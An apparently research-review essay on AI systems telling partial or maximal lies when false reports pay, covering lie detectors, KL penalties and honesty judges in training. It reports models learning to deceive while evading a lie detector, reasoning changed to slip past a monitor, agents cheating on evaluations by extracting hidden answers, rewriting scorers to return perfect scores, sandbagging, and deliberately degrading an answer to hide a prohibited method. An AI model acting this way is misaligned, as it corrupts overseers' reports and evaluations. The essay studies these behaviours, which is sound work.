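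If the detector catches a share $d$ of lies, the average reward for a lie is $2(1-d) - d$, or $2 - 3d$, which is less than the reward for the truth when $d$ is above one third. But this calculation applies only if the system can't find lies the detector tends to miss. When models generated their own answers during training and could explore, some ended up deceiving in more than 85 percent of their answers while evading the detector. Others became honest when the detector was accurate enough or a separate penalty kept them close enough to an honest starting model. Models that learned from a fixed set of answers, and so explored less, deceived less than 25 percent of the time at realistic detection rates.

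The experiment used simulated grader preferences and small models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, that already had some honesty training. Each answer was either honest or deceptive, so the experiment can't show whether training limits the size of lies. It does show that penalizing caught lies can teach models to evade detection instead of being honest.

### What developers ask for in writing

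Two large developers have published the rules they want their systems to follow. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which Anthropic published in January 2026, says that Claude models should not tell even white lies, such as praising an unwelcome gift. It does not make honesty a hard constraint, its term for absolute prohibitions such as the one on helping with a bioweapons attack, but says honesty should work almost like one. For harm, it instead asks Claude to weigh how severe, widespread and reversible the damage would be.

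OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) also forbids white lies, but explicit instructions from a developer or user can override the rule. In one example, a developer tells a bot called Fred to hide that it runs on GPT-4, and OpenAI approves of the reply "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred." Anthropic lets a business give Claude another name and have it avoid confirming what it is, but Claude must never directly deny being Claude.

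OpenAI ranks lies, though not by size. When someone probes for confidential information, it prefers a refusal to a lie of omission, and a lie of omission to an outright false statement. The December 2025 and August 2026 revisions of the Spec both included small edits, but OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no change to the rule on lying.

A ban on white lies still allows some lies to be treated as worse than others. Suppose the agent that fixed six faults could report six, seven or ten, and a judge has to rank the three reports. Under either company's rules, the judge should rank six first, but neither company's honesty rule determines whether seven is better than ten. Treating seven and ten as equally bad creates a fixed cost of lying, while preferring seven creates a cost that depends on the size of the lie. Anthropic's advice on harm could be a reason to prefer seven, because a larger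 misstatement may do more damage.

The choice could matter in practice because Anthropic uses its constitution directly in training, including to rank responses, as Azar reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026). Askell and Carlsmith write that training even a narrow behavior often has broad effects on how Claude understands itself, so a penalty for lying in one kind of task might make it more honest in others. They also warn that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. OpenAI likewise describes its rules partly as a training target, not a claim that its models already follow them perfectly, in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026).

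Written exceptions to honesty rules can also remove a system's restraint. An explicit instruction to lie overrides OpenAI's rule. Both companies also exempt statements that nobody expects to be true, such as invented statistics for a satirical article. If a system treats a die-roll experiment as role-play, it may claim the maximum even though it would be honest with a customer.

### Grading lies by severity

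A developer could ask graders to take more points off for bigger lies. As with people, this produces partial lies only if each further step of exaggeration loses more points than the last, as when the deduction grows with the square of the exaggeration. Raising the reward for each reported fault then leads the agent to exaggerate more, so this kind of restraint weakens gradually.

Real graders may use categories instead of a formula. OpenAI labels some sample answers in the Spec as having "minor issues" and others as violations, though these labels explain the rules and are not rewards. Suppose a grader deducted one point for overstating by up to three faults and eight points for anything more. An agent that had fixed two faults would do best to claim five, because the larger deduction would outweigh any gain from claiming more. One that had fixed four would claim seven. The agent that had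 fixed more would report more, as a lie-size cost predicts, but both would overstate by exactly three faults, the most the grader treats as minor.

A grader can penalise bigger lies more heavily only if he knows roughly what the truth was. Otherwise he can penalise a claim for being large, but not for being far from the truth. The agent might then learn to avoid claiming ten fixes, however many it had made, which would look more like a concern for image or plausibility than a lie-size cost.

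### The penalty for drifting from the original model

Some restraint may come from a part of training that has nothing to do with honesty. Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward when the model's answers differ too much from those it gave before reinforcement learning. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) describes this as typical. The penalty keeps the language fluent and, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, keeps answers close to the kind that the grader was trained to judge.

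Write $\pi_0(y)$ for the probability that the original model gives answer $y$, and $\pi(y)$ for the probability after training. The training procedure looks for the $\pi$ that maximises

$$
\text{average reward} \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} .
$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, which is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they diverge. The number $\beta$ sets the price of diverging. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short proof that the best solution is

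$$
\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta} ,
$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$. Training therefore keeps the original probabilities but multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward. Physicists have long known this formula, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

As an illustration, suppose a model has to report a quantity whose true value is 50. Before reinforcement learning, its reports follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. The grader gives 0.2 points of reward for each unit reported, and $\beta$ is 1. Then

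$$
\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; e^{-(y-50)^2/50} \times e^{\,0.2y} \;\propto\; e^{-(y-55)^2/50} .
$$

The new reports follow a bell curve of the same width with an average of 55. To see why the average stops there, compare what the model gains and loses by moving the whole curve:

| Average report | 50 | 52.5 | 55 | 57.5 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra reward | 0 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.500 | 2.000 |
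| KL penalty | 0 | 0.125 | 0.500 | 1.125 | 2.000 |
| Net gain | 0 | 0.375 | **0.500** | 0.375 | 0 |

The penalty rises with the square of the distance, like the squared lie-size cost that makes people stop at a partial lie. The result is a moderate exaggeration, although nothing in the training refers to honesty. The exaggeration appears only on average, since about 16 percent of the new reports still fall below 50.

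The resemblance is limited, because the penalty measures distance from what the original model would have reported, not from the truth. If the original reports averaged 40 when the truth was 50, the same training would move them to 45, and the penalty for becoming more accurate would equal the earlier penalty for exaggerating. The size of the shift also depends on how uncertain the original model was. With a standard deviation of 1 instead of 5, the average would rise only from 50 to 50.2, and with a standard deviation of 10 it would rise to 70. A model trained this way would exaggerate most about the things it had been least sure of, which a human lie-size cost doesn't predict.

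The cost accelerates because the original model's errors cluster around the truth. A die roll gives a different result. Suppose the original model, when told what it rolled, reports the payoff correctly 95 percent of the time and gives each of the other five payoffs 1 percent of the time. Every lie is then equally unlikely, whatever its size. With one point of reward per franc and $\beta$ again at 1, the formula gives these reports for a fair die, with the Zurich students for comparison:

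| Payoff reported (francs) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model (%) | 5 | 9 | 13 | 17 | 22 | 33 |
| Zurich students (%) | 6 | 7 | 12 | 13 | 27 | 35 |

The model reports too many 4s without any lie-size cost or concern for its image. The KL penalty works like a fixed cost, but the model chooses its answers at random, with higher-paying ones more likely, so some of its lies are 4s rather than 5s. I chose the numbers for simplicity, and they do not describe any real system, but the example shows that human-looking reports are not enough to establish an analogue of image concern. For any given roll, this model's chance of making each report would be the same whether or not the experimenter could see the die, and whether a 5 was common or rare.

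A larger reward or a smaller $\beta$ weakens the restraint. In the bell-curve example, doubling the reward per unit moves the average from 55 to 60. In the die example, after a roll worth nothing, the trained model reports it truthfully 29 percent of the time. With double the reward, it does so only 0.4 percent of the time and claims 5 francs 86 percent of the time. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the model almost always gives whichever answer earns the most among those the original model could have given.

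Real training only approximates the formula. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that practical methods optimise substitutes for this objective, whether the reward comes from human preferences or from checking the answer. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, staying closer to an honest original model favoured honesty, which is some evidence that the penalty matters in practice. If the original model were dishonest, the same penalty would help keep the trained model dishonest.

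### Judges who reward the look of honesty

A judge who can't see the truth must rely on appearances, such as a modest number, an admitted fault or a careful tone. Suppose the agent that fixes faults gets up to five extra points for seeming honest, and its judge rates a claim of nine as 90 percent likely to be true and a claim of ten as only 60 percent likely. Claiming nine then earns 9 + 4.5 = 13.5 points and claiming ten earns 10 + 3 = 13, so the agent should learn to claim nine.

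The system should claim nine even when it has fixed all ten faults, because the judge would be equally suspicious of a true claim of ten. Training of this kind could therefore lead a system both to tell partial lies and to hide good results, as concern for their image can lead people to do. If the reward for each fault doubled and the bonus for seeming honest stayed the same, a claim of ten would earn 23 points and a claim of nine 22.5, so the system would no longer hold back from claiming ten.

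Real systems have adapted to what a judge can see. Cundy and Gleave describe work by Baker and colleagues, who used a monitor to read a model's written reasoning and penalised the model when it revealed plans to cheat on a task. The reasoning changed so that it no longer set off the monitor. Pressure from a judge doesn't always have this effect. Cundy and Gleave also cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced flattery by using a detector to select answers.

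Neither result shows that a system has learned an analogue of image concern. That would require its reports to change when its judges could see the truth. An agent whose judges never knew the truth has had no chance to learn this, and might still report nine to someone who could see that it had fixed ten. To teach this, a developer would need some judges who knew the truth and others who didn't, and the agent would need a way to tell them apart.

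It is also hard to say what it would mean for a system to value looking honest for its own sake, since looking honest always leads to reward in training. As with people, the practical test is whether the system still avoids suspicious claims when it has good evidence that being disbelieved will have no consequences.

### Checks that a system can predict

A plausibility concern needs no judge who cares about honesty. It needs checks that are more likely to catch improbable claims, and a system that can predict them. Suppose the agent has fixed six faults, earns one point for each fault it claims and gets nothing if a check exposes a false report. Few agents fix all ten, so the checker looks most closely at high claims:

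| Claim | 6 (true) | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a check (%) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| Average reward | 6.0 | 6.3 | **6.4** | 6.3 | 4.0 |

The best claim is eight. If the job were so easy that agents often fixed every fault, the checker might examine claims of ten only 20 percent of the time. A false claim of ten would then earn 8 points on average, and the agent should make it. The definition requires this response to prior probability.

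The detector in Cundy and Gleave's experiment instead checks for signs of deception inside the model, so a small lie isn't necessarily harder to detect than a big one. A system that only had to avoid this detector would gain nothing by choosing a plausible number, unless plausible lies also produced weaker signs of deception.

A system could learn to avoid improbable claims without predicting whether each claim will be checked. If checks led to penalties for high numbers throughout training, the system might keep claiming eight out of habit after the checks stopped. A system that estimates the chance of a check from its instructions and surroundings could adapt to a new checker at once, but it could also notice that there was no checker and claim ten.

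The reasons developers give for honesty might also affect what a system learns. Askell and Carlsmith wrote the constitution mainly for Claude to read, and they usually explain its rules. One of their arguments for strict honesty is that Claude talks to so many people that a few lies could badly damage trust in it. A system that learned only this argument would have less reason to be honest when a lie was certain to stay hidden. Askell and Carlsmith also present honesty as a core part of good character, which is a reason to be honest even when no one would discover the lie.

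### Copying people

A language model could also tell partial lies by imitating people. Its training text may include stories about padded expense claims, advice on sounding believable and published results from die-roll experiments. A model that has learned to continue such text could report a 4 because 4 is a likely next word, without any cost of lying affecting its answer.

There is little direct evidence for this route. Askell and Carlsmith expect Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default because of the role human text plays in its training. That makes it plausible that a model would copy some human dishonesty, but it doesn't show that a model copies partial lies in particular.

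A model that copies human text might learn only that people often claim the second-highest payoff. It would then claim 4 francs even if the experimenter could see the roll, which few people would do. Another model might learn from the same text that people lie less when someone can check and that they avoid claims that look too lucky. Its reports would respond to observation and odds much as a person's do, so by the definition its training would contain an analogue of the human motive, even though it had only learned what people tend to say.

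This kind of restraint depends on which people the model is imitating. A prompt about a reckless gambler might produce a maximal lie even if the reward and the chance of a check stayed the same. Reinforcement learning could also remove the habit if larger claims earned more reward. A KL penalty would slow this down by keeping the model close to the original, which learned to write like people. If the original model often claimed 4 francs, the penalty would help preserve those claims.

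Researchers could test for copying by keeping the payoffs the same but using unfamiliar symbols and an unfamiliar story. A model that has only memorised how people behave with dice should lose the pattern. One that has learned to respond to rewards or checks should show the pattern again once it understands what each symbol pays and who can verify its report.

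## What AI systems do when a false report pays

Most published experiments on AI systems measure how often a system misreports, but not by how much. Suppose two AI agents each overstate their results in 30 percent of their tasks. When they do, the first always claims a perfect score, while the second adds a single point. A researcher who records only whether each report was true will rate the two agents the same, although only the second tells partial lies.

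In many of these experiments, the system cannot choose how large a lie to tell. A program passes its tests or fails them, and an agent keeps a promise or breaks it. The system is like someone who has lost a coin toss and can tell only one lie, that they won.

### How often models lie

One common way of measuring lies ignores their size. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025), which mainly studied the small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, used some prompts that told the model to mislead and others that gave it a motive, such as a salesperson's job of selling a product by any means. The paper defined the probability of lying as one minus the probability of a true answer under such a prompt. If the true answer were 50, false answers of 51 and 5,000 would count equally.

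*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) is a standard test of honesty under pressure. As *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) explains, it compares a model's statements under pressure with the beliefs researchers draw out of it, which separates dishonesty from error. The MASK researchers also estimated how strongly each model preferred honest outcomes to dishonest ones. Models with a stronger preference for honest outcomes lied less often, though the correlation was moderate. The researchers suggest a model may lie when this preference is too weak to outweigh its other goals.

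That resembles a personal threshold for lying, but it would also fit a cost that grew with the size of the lie, because in either case a model with a stronger dislike of lying would tell fewer lies. To tell the two apart, the test would need statements that a model could falsify by different amounts.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) also tested whether models keep promises. The prompt told a model which action it had publicly announced in a game with other agents, then asked what it would actually do. The paper separates broken promises that raised the model's payoff without hurting the group from those that left the group worse off. This sorts lies by the harm they do, which need not match how far they are from the truth.

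Even how often a model lies can depend heavily on the game. *When Agents Lie* tested three leading models in six games of ten rounds each, and the same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly all its announcements in another. Most of the broken announcements were deliberate in at least the sense that the model's private plan already included the different action.

### Die rolls reported to order

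In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) gave language models the die-roll task. The models reported rolls for people, who wrote their instructions in ordinary language. Each report paid 1 to 6 US cents, depending on the number reported. Full cheating meant reporting a 6 every time, and partial cheating meant inflating the total by less than that.

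Each model received 55 instructions whose writers said they wanted full cheating. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 percent of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79 percent. In a similar experiment, the models declared income for tax, and full cheating meant declaring nothing. They complied roughly 60 percent of the time.

These were the largest possible lies, but the people giving the instructions had chosen their size. The results show that any reluctance to tell a big lie was usually too weak to override an instruction, but not how much the models would have claimed if they had been free to choose. Requests for partial cheating left the models more choice, but their responses were noisy, perhaps because the requests were ambiguous.

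Köbis and colleagues also tried warnings. The most effective one, placed at the end of the user's message, read "you are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances." With milder or more distant warnings, full cheating usually remained the most common response, except in GPT-4. All four models came out in 2023 or 2024, so the percentages may not hold for current systems.

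### Exaggeration without restraint

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) provides a better measure of lie size. A model saw a number between 0 and 1 and sent a message to a receiver, who would then choose a number. The receiver did best by matching the true number. The model did best if the receiver's choice exceeded the true number by a set amount, called the bias, which the prompt stated. The bias was 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12.

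The experiment covered eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and nearly 40,000 messages. Hasani Balyani and colleagues left Llama-3.3-70B out of the combined results because it broke the required format too often. When the bias was zero, every model reported the true number. Otherwise, they typically reported the true number plus the bias. When the bias was 0.01, 99.5 percent of reports came within 0.002 of that sum. Reports were almost the same whether the prompt stressed honesty or told the model to maximise its payoff.

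If the receiver took reports at face value, these would be the most profitable lies available, even though they look like partial lies. A model that saw 0.50 and had a bias of 0.12 would report about 0.62, although it could have claimed 1. A receiver who believed a claim of 1 would overshoot the number that maximized the model's payoff.

The size of the exaggeration can therefore reveal whether a lie-size cost was holding the models back. Write $x$ for the true number, $b$ for the bias and $r$ for the report. The model's loss in the game is the squared distance between the receiver's choice and $x + b$. If the model also had a squared lying cost with weight $k$, and expected the receiver to believe it, it would choose $r$ to minimise

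$$
(r - x - b)^2 + k(r - x)^2 , \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = x + \frac{b}{1 + k} .
$$

If $k$ were 1, a bias of 0.12 would produce an exaggeration of only 0.06. The models added roughly the whole bias, which implies a $k$ close to zero. They also exaggerated when the bias was 0.01. A fixed lying cost should have made them honest in that case, because a believed lie improves the payoff by only 0.0001, compared with 0.0144 when the bias is 0.12.

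These reports may not have been lies, though. Most messages were bare numbers, and a model could have meant 0.62 as a recommendation to the receiver. That would explain why a reminder about honesty changed nothing. If the message had to complete the sentence "The true number is", a false number would be much easier to interpret.

The exaggeration also gained the models nothing. The receiver was a statistical procedure that estimated from the messages how reports related to true numbers, so it subtracted the constant excess, as the receiver does in Kartik's model.

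### Cheating for a score

Cheating can make a large difference to a measured result without telling us anything about the size of the lie. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates the abilities of AI systems, published a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimated the model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. The answer depended on what METR did with attempts to cheat:

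| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discard them | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 | |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it used intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests used to score its work. METR classified such attempts as cheating but did not measure whether the model then aimed for the best possible score or a more modest one.

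*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) compared the cheating rates of seven models in 420 teams. Each team had three agents under study and a fourth that kept silent, posted an honest message or posted a deviant one. Each percentage below comes from 60 agents:

| Model | Silent peer (%) | Honest peer (%) | Deviant peer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
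| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 45 | 98 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 73 | 77 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78 | 73 | 90 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated more after a deviant message from a peer and less after an honest one. This looks more like following an example than fearing suspicion, since an agent that feared suspicion might be more careful after seeing a peer cheat. The other models changed much less. GPT-5.6 Sol never opened the messages, so its constant cheating rate doesn't show that it would have ignored them.

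Sixty runs of one model are more like sixty decisions by one person than decisions by sixty people, so these rates also don't correspond to shares of honest and dishonest people. If the model cheated whenever the gain passed a fixed threshold, it would cheat in either all or none of the runs with the same gain. Rates in between could come from random variation in the model's choices or from differences in how each run developed.

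### Answers that looked too good

An earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview came closer to a human partial lie. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, lists the incident among cases where the model broke a rule and then tried to hide it. The model had obtained the exact answer to an estimation question by a prohibited method. It then tried to solve the question itself and reasoned that its submitted answer should not be "too accurate".

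A lie-size cost would not explain this, because it would give no reason to move away from the correct answer. The model seems to have made its answer less accurate so that the result would look honestly earned. That fits either an image concern or a plausibility concern, because its reasoning about suspicion doesn't show whether it was avoiding consequences. A model's written reasoning also may not reflect what determined its answer.

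Such concealment appeared in fewer than 0.001 percent of interactions. According to *Section 4a*, the most severe incidents came before the training changes that most improved the final model. The case shows that a model can choose a believable answer over the best one, but not how often a model that cheats will do so.

*Reward Hacking*, from the same set of notes, lists cases from tests for sandbagging, which means deliberately hiding an ability. In two cases, the model changed the scoring system to always return perfect scores. In another, which may or may not have been sandbagging, it chose a less suspicious submission over a nearly perfect one. So the same model could aim for the maximum score in one setting and hold back in another.

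### Does checking change the report?

In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues varied which reports a checker would examine. A model answered a question and then rated how much each part of the input had influenced its answer, from 0 to 1. To check a rating, the checker changed that part of the input several times and counted how often the answer changed. The model lost points equal to the square of the gap between its rating and the checker's estimate.

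Suppose every part has a true influence of 0.5, and the checker tries three changes for each part it examines. Three trials give a rough estimate, so even an honest rating of 0.5 loses about 0.083 points per check on average, while a rating of 0 loses about 0.333. Honest ratings therefore lose less if the checker chooses parts without regard to the ratings. But if it examines only the parts that the model rates as important, a model that rates everything at 0 is never checked and loses nothing.

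Zhang and colleagues gave five commercial models this kind of choice and spelled out the payoffs. The models switched almost completely between honest and suppressed reports as the audit rule changed. This is good evidence that models can adjust false reports to avoid a check, as a plausibility concern requires, but weaker evidence that they would do so if they had to work out the risk themselves.

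In that experiment, extreme false reports earned the most. Zhang and colleagues also show how a different reward rule could favour partial lies. Suppose the model earns a bonus whenever the checker examines a part that the model rated above zero. In their example, an agent that calculated perfectly would rate irrelevant parts at about 0.39. A higher rating would attract more checks and earn more bonuses, but the larger penalty for error would outweigh the gain.

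The human test of observability keeps the payment fixed and changes only whether someone can see the true outcome. None of these AI experiments quite does that. In most AI experiments, the researchers' software records the truth, so a comparable test would have to change what the model has reason to believe about that record. For example, a researcher could have a program roll a die for the model and tell the model, truthfully, either that the log contains the roll or that the program deletes the roll before anyone can look.

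The other human tests would be as easy to set up. None of these experiments made the top outcome rarer while keeping the payments the same, as Gneezy and colleagues did with people. None compared a judge who could cancel the payment for a doubtful claim with one who had the same doubts but no power over payment. Cost is probably not the obstacle, since the main run of *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* cost about 51 dollars in model fees.

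### Other reasons for a second-best claim

If a model often claimed 4 francs in the Zurich game, the cause might be how software selects its words. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) explains that a model assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word, and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature changes those probabilities. A low temperature makes the most likely word even more likely, a high one makes the probabilities more even, and at zero the software always picks the most likely word.

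Suppose a model has rolled a 6, worth nothing, and at a temperature of 1 it reports 5 francs with a probability of 64 percent, 4 francs with 32 percent and the truth with 4 percent. Changing the temperature alone would have this effect:

| Temperature | Reports 0 (%) | Reports 4 (%) | Reports 5 (%) | Partial lies as a share of all lies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
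| 1 | 4 | 32 | 64 | 33 |
| 2 | 13 | 36 | 51 | 41 |

Researchers can check for this effect by varying the temperature, or by testing whether the share of 4s changes with observation and odds at a fixed temperature. The effect is harder to predict when a model writes out its reasoning first, because the random choices also affect the reasoning. Reasoning can also make a model more honest, as *Think Before You Lie* (2026) found for Gemma-3, Qwen-3 and Olmo-3 in moral dilemmas.

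Results are also hard to interpret when researchers ask a model to imagine a die roll or think of a number. Language models tend to favour certain numbers, so an excess of 4s might have nothing to do with the payment. There may also be no true outcome to misreport, since the model need not choose a number before writing one. Researchers can avoid both problems by having a separate program draw the number and show it to the model.

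Models' training data may also include descriptions of the experiment. Hasani Balyani and colleagues faced this problem because their game has a well-known theoretical solution, in which the sender divides the range into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the number. GPT-5.5 stated a correct interval in 65 to 80 percent of its messages when told how many intervals the solution had, but in at most 2 percent when given an impossible number of intervals. They could not tell whether the model had calculated the solution or reproduced a formula from its training data.

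Only Gemini 3.5 Flash regularly corrected the false hint, stating the true solution in 9 to 35 percent of its messages. Yet none of the models played the solution without a hint, so a model that is familiar with a published result won't necessarily copy it.

*Do Language Models Mix?* calls it an open question whether a language model treats a task with promised payment as hypothetical or real. The distinction may matter because Holt and Laury, whom the paper cites, found that larger real payments make people more cautious when choosing between lotteries, but larger hypothetical payments do not. If doubling the stated payment didn't change a model's reports, its restraint might not depend on the stakes, or the payment might have had no influence on it. *Artificial Effort* (2026) can help examine whether payment matters, since it offers models payment for correct answers in some prompts but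 not others. It also varies whether the prompt asks the model to simulate a human, a request that could otherwise make human-like answers look like the model's own behavior.

Small changes to a prompt can greatly affect how much agents cheat. *CheatBench* (2026), which compared nine agents, repeated an earlier chess experiment whose prompt asked agents to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms". When the prompt instead asked agents to demonstrate "chess ability with other players", cheating fell sharply. The original wording may have suggested to agents that winning mattered more than playing fairly. In other tasks, adding "Don't cheat!" sometimes reduced cheating substantially but did not reliably stop it.

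A system may also behave well because it recognises a test. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment, and warned that a future model with fewer visible faults might have learned to avoid detection. *CheatBench* found that agents did not cheat less in runs where they said they suspected a test of their honesty. However, blatant opportunities to cheat could both raise suspicion and encourage cheating, which might hide any restraining effect of suspicion. Telling randomly chosen agents about the test would avoid that problem, although some might take the announcement as an instruction to be honest.
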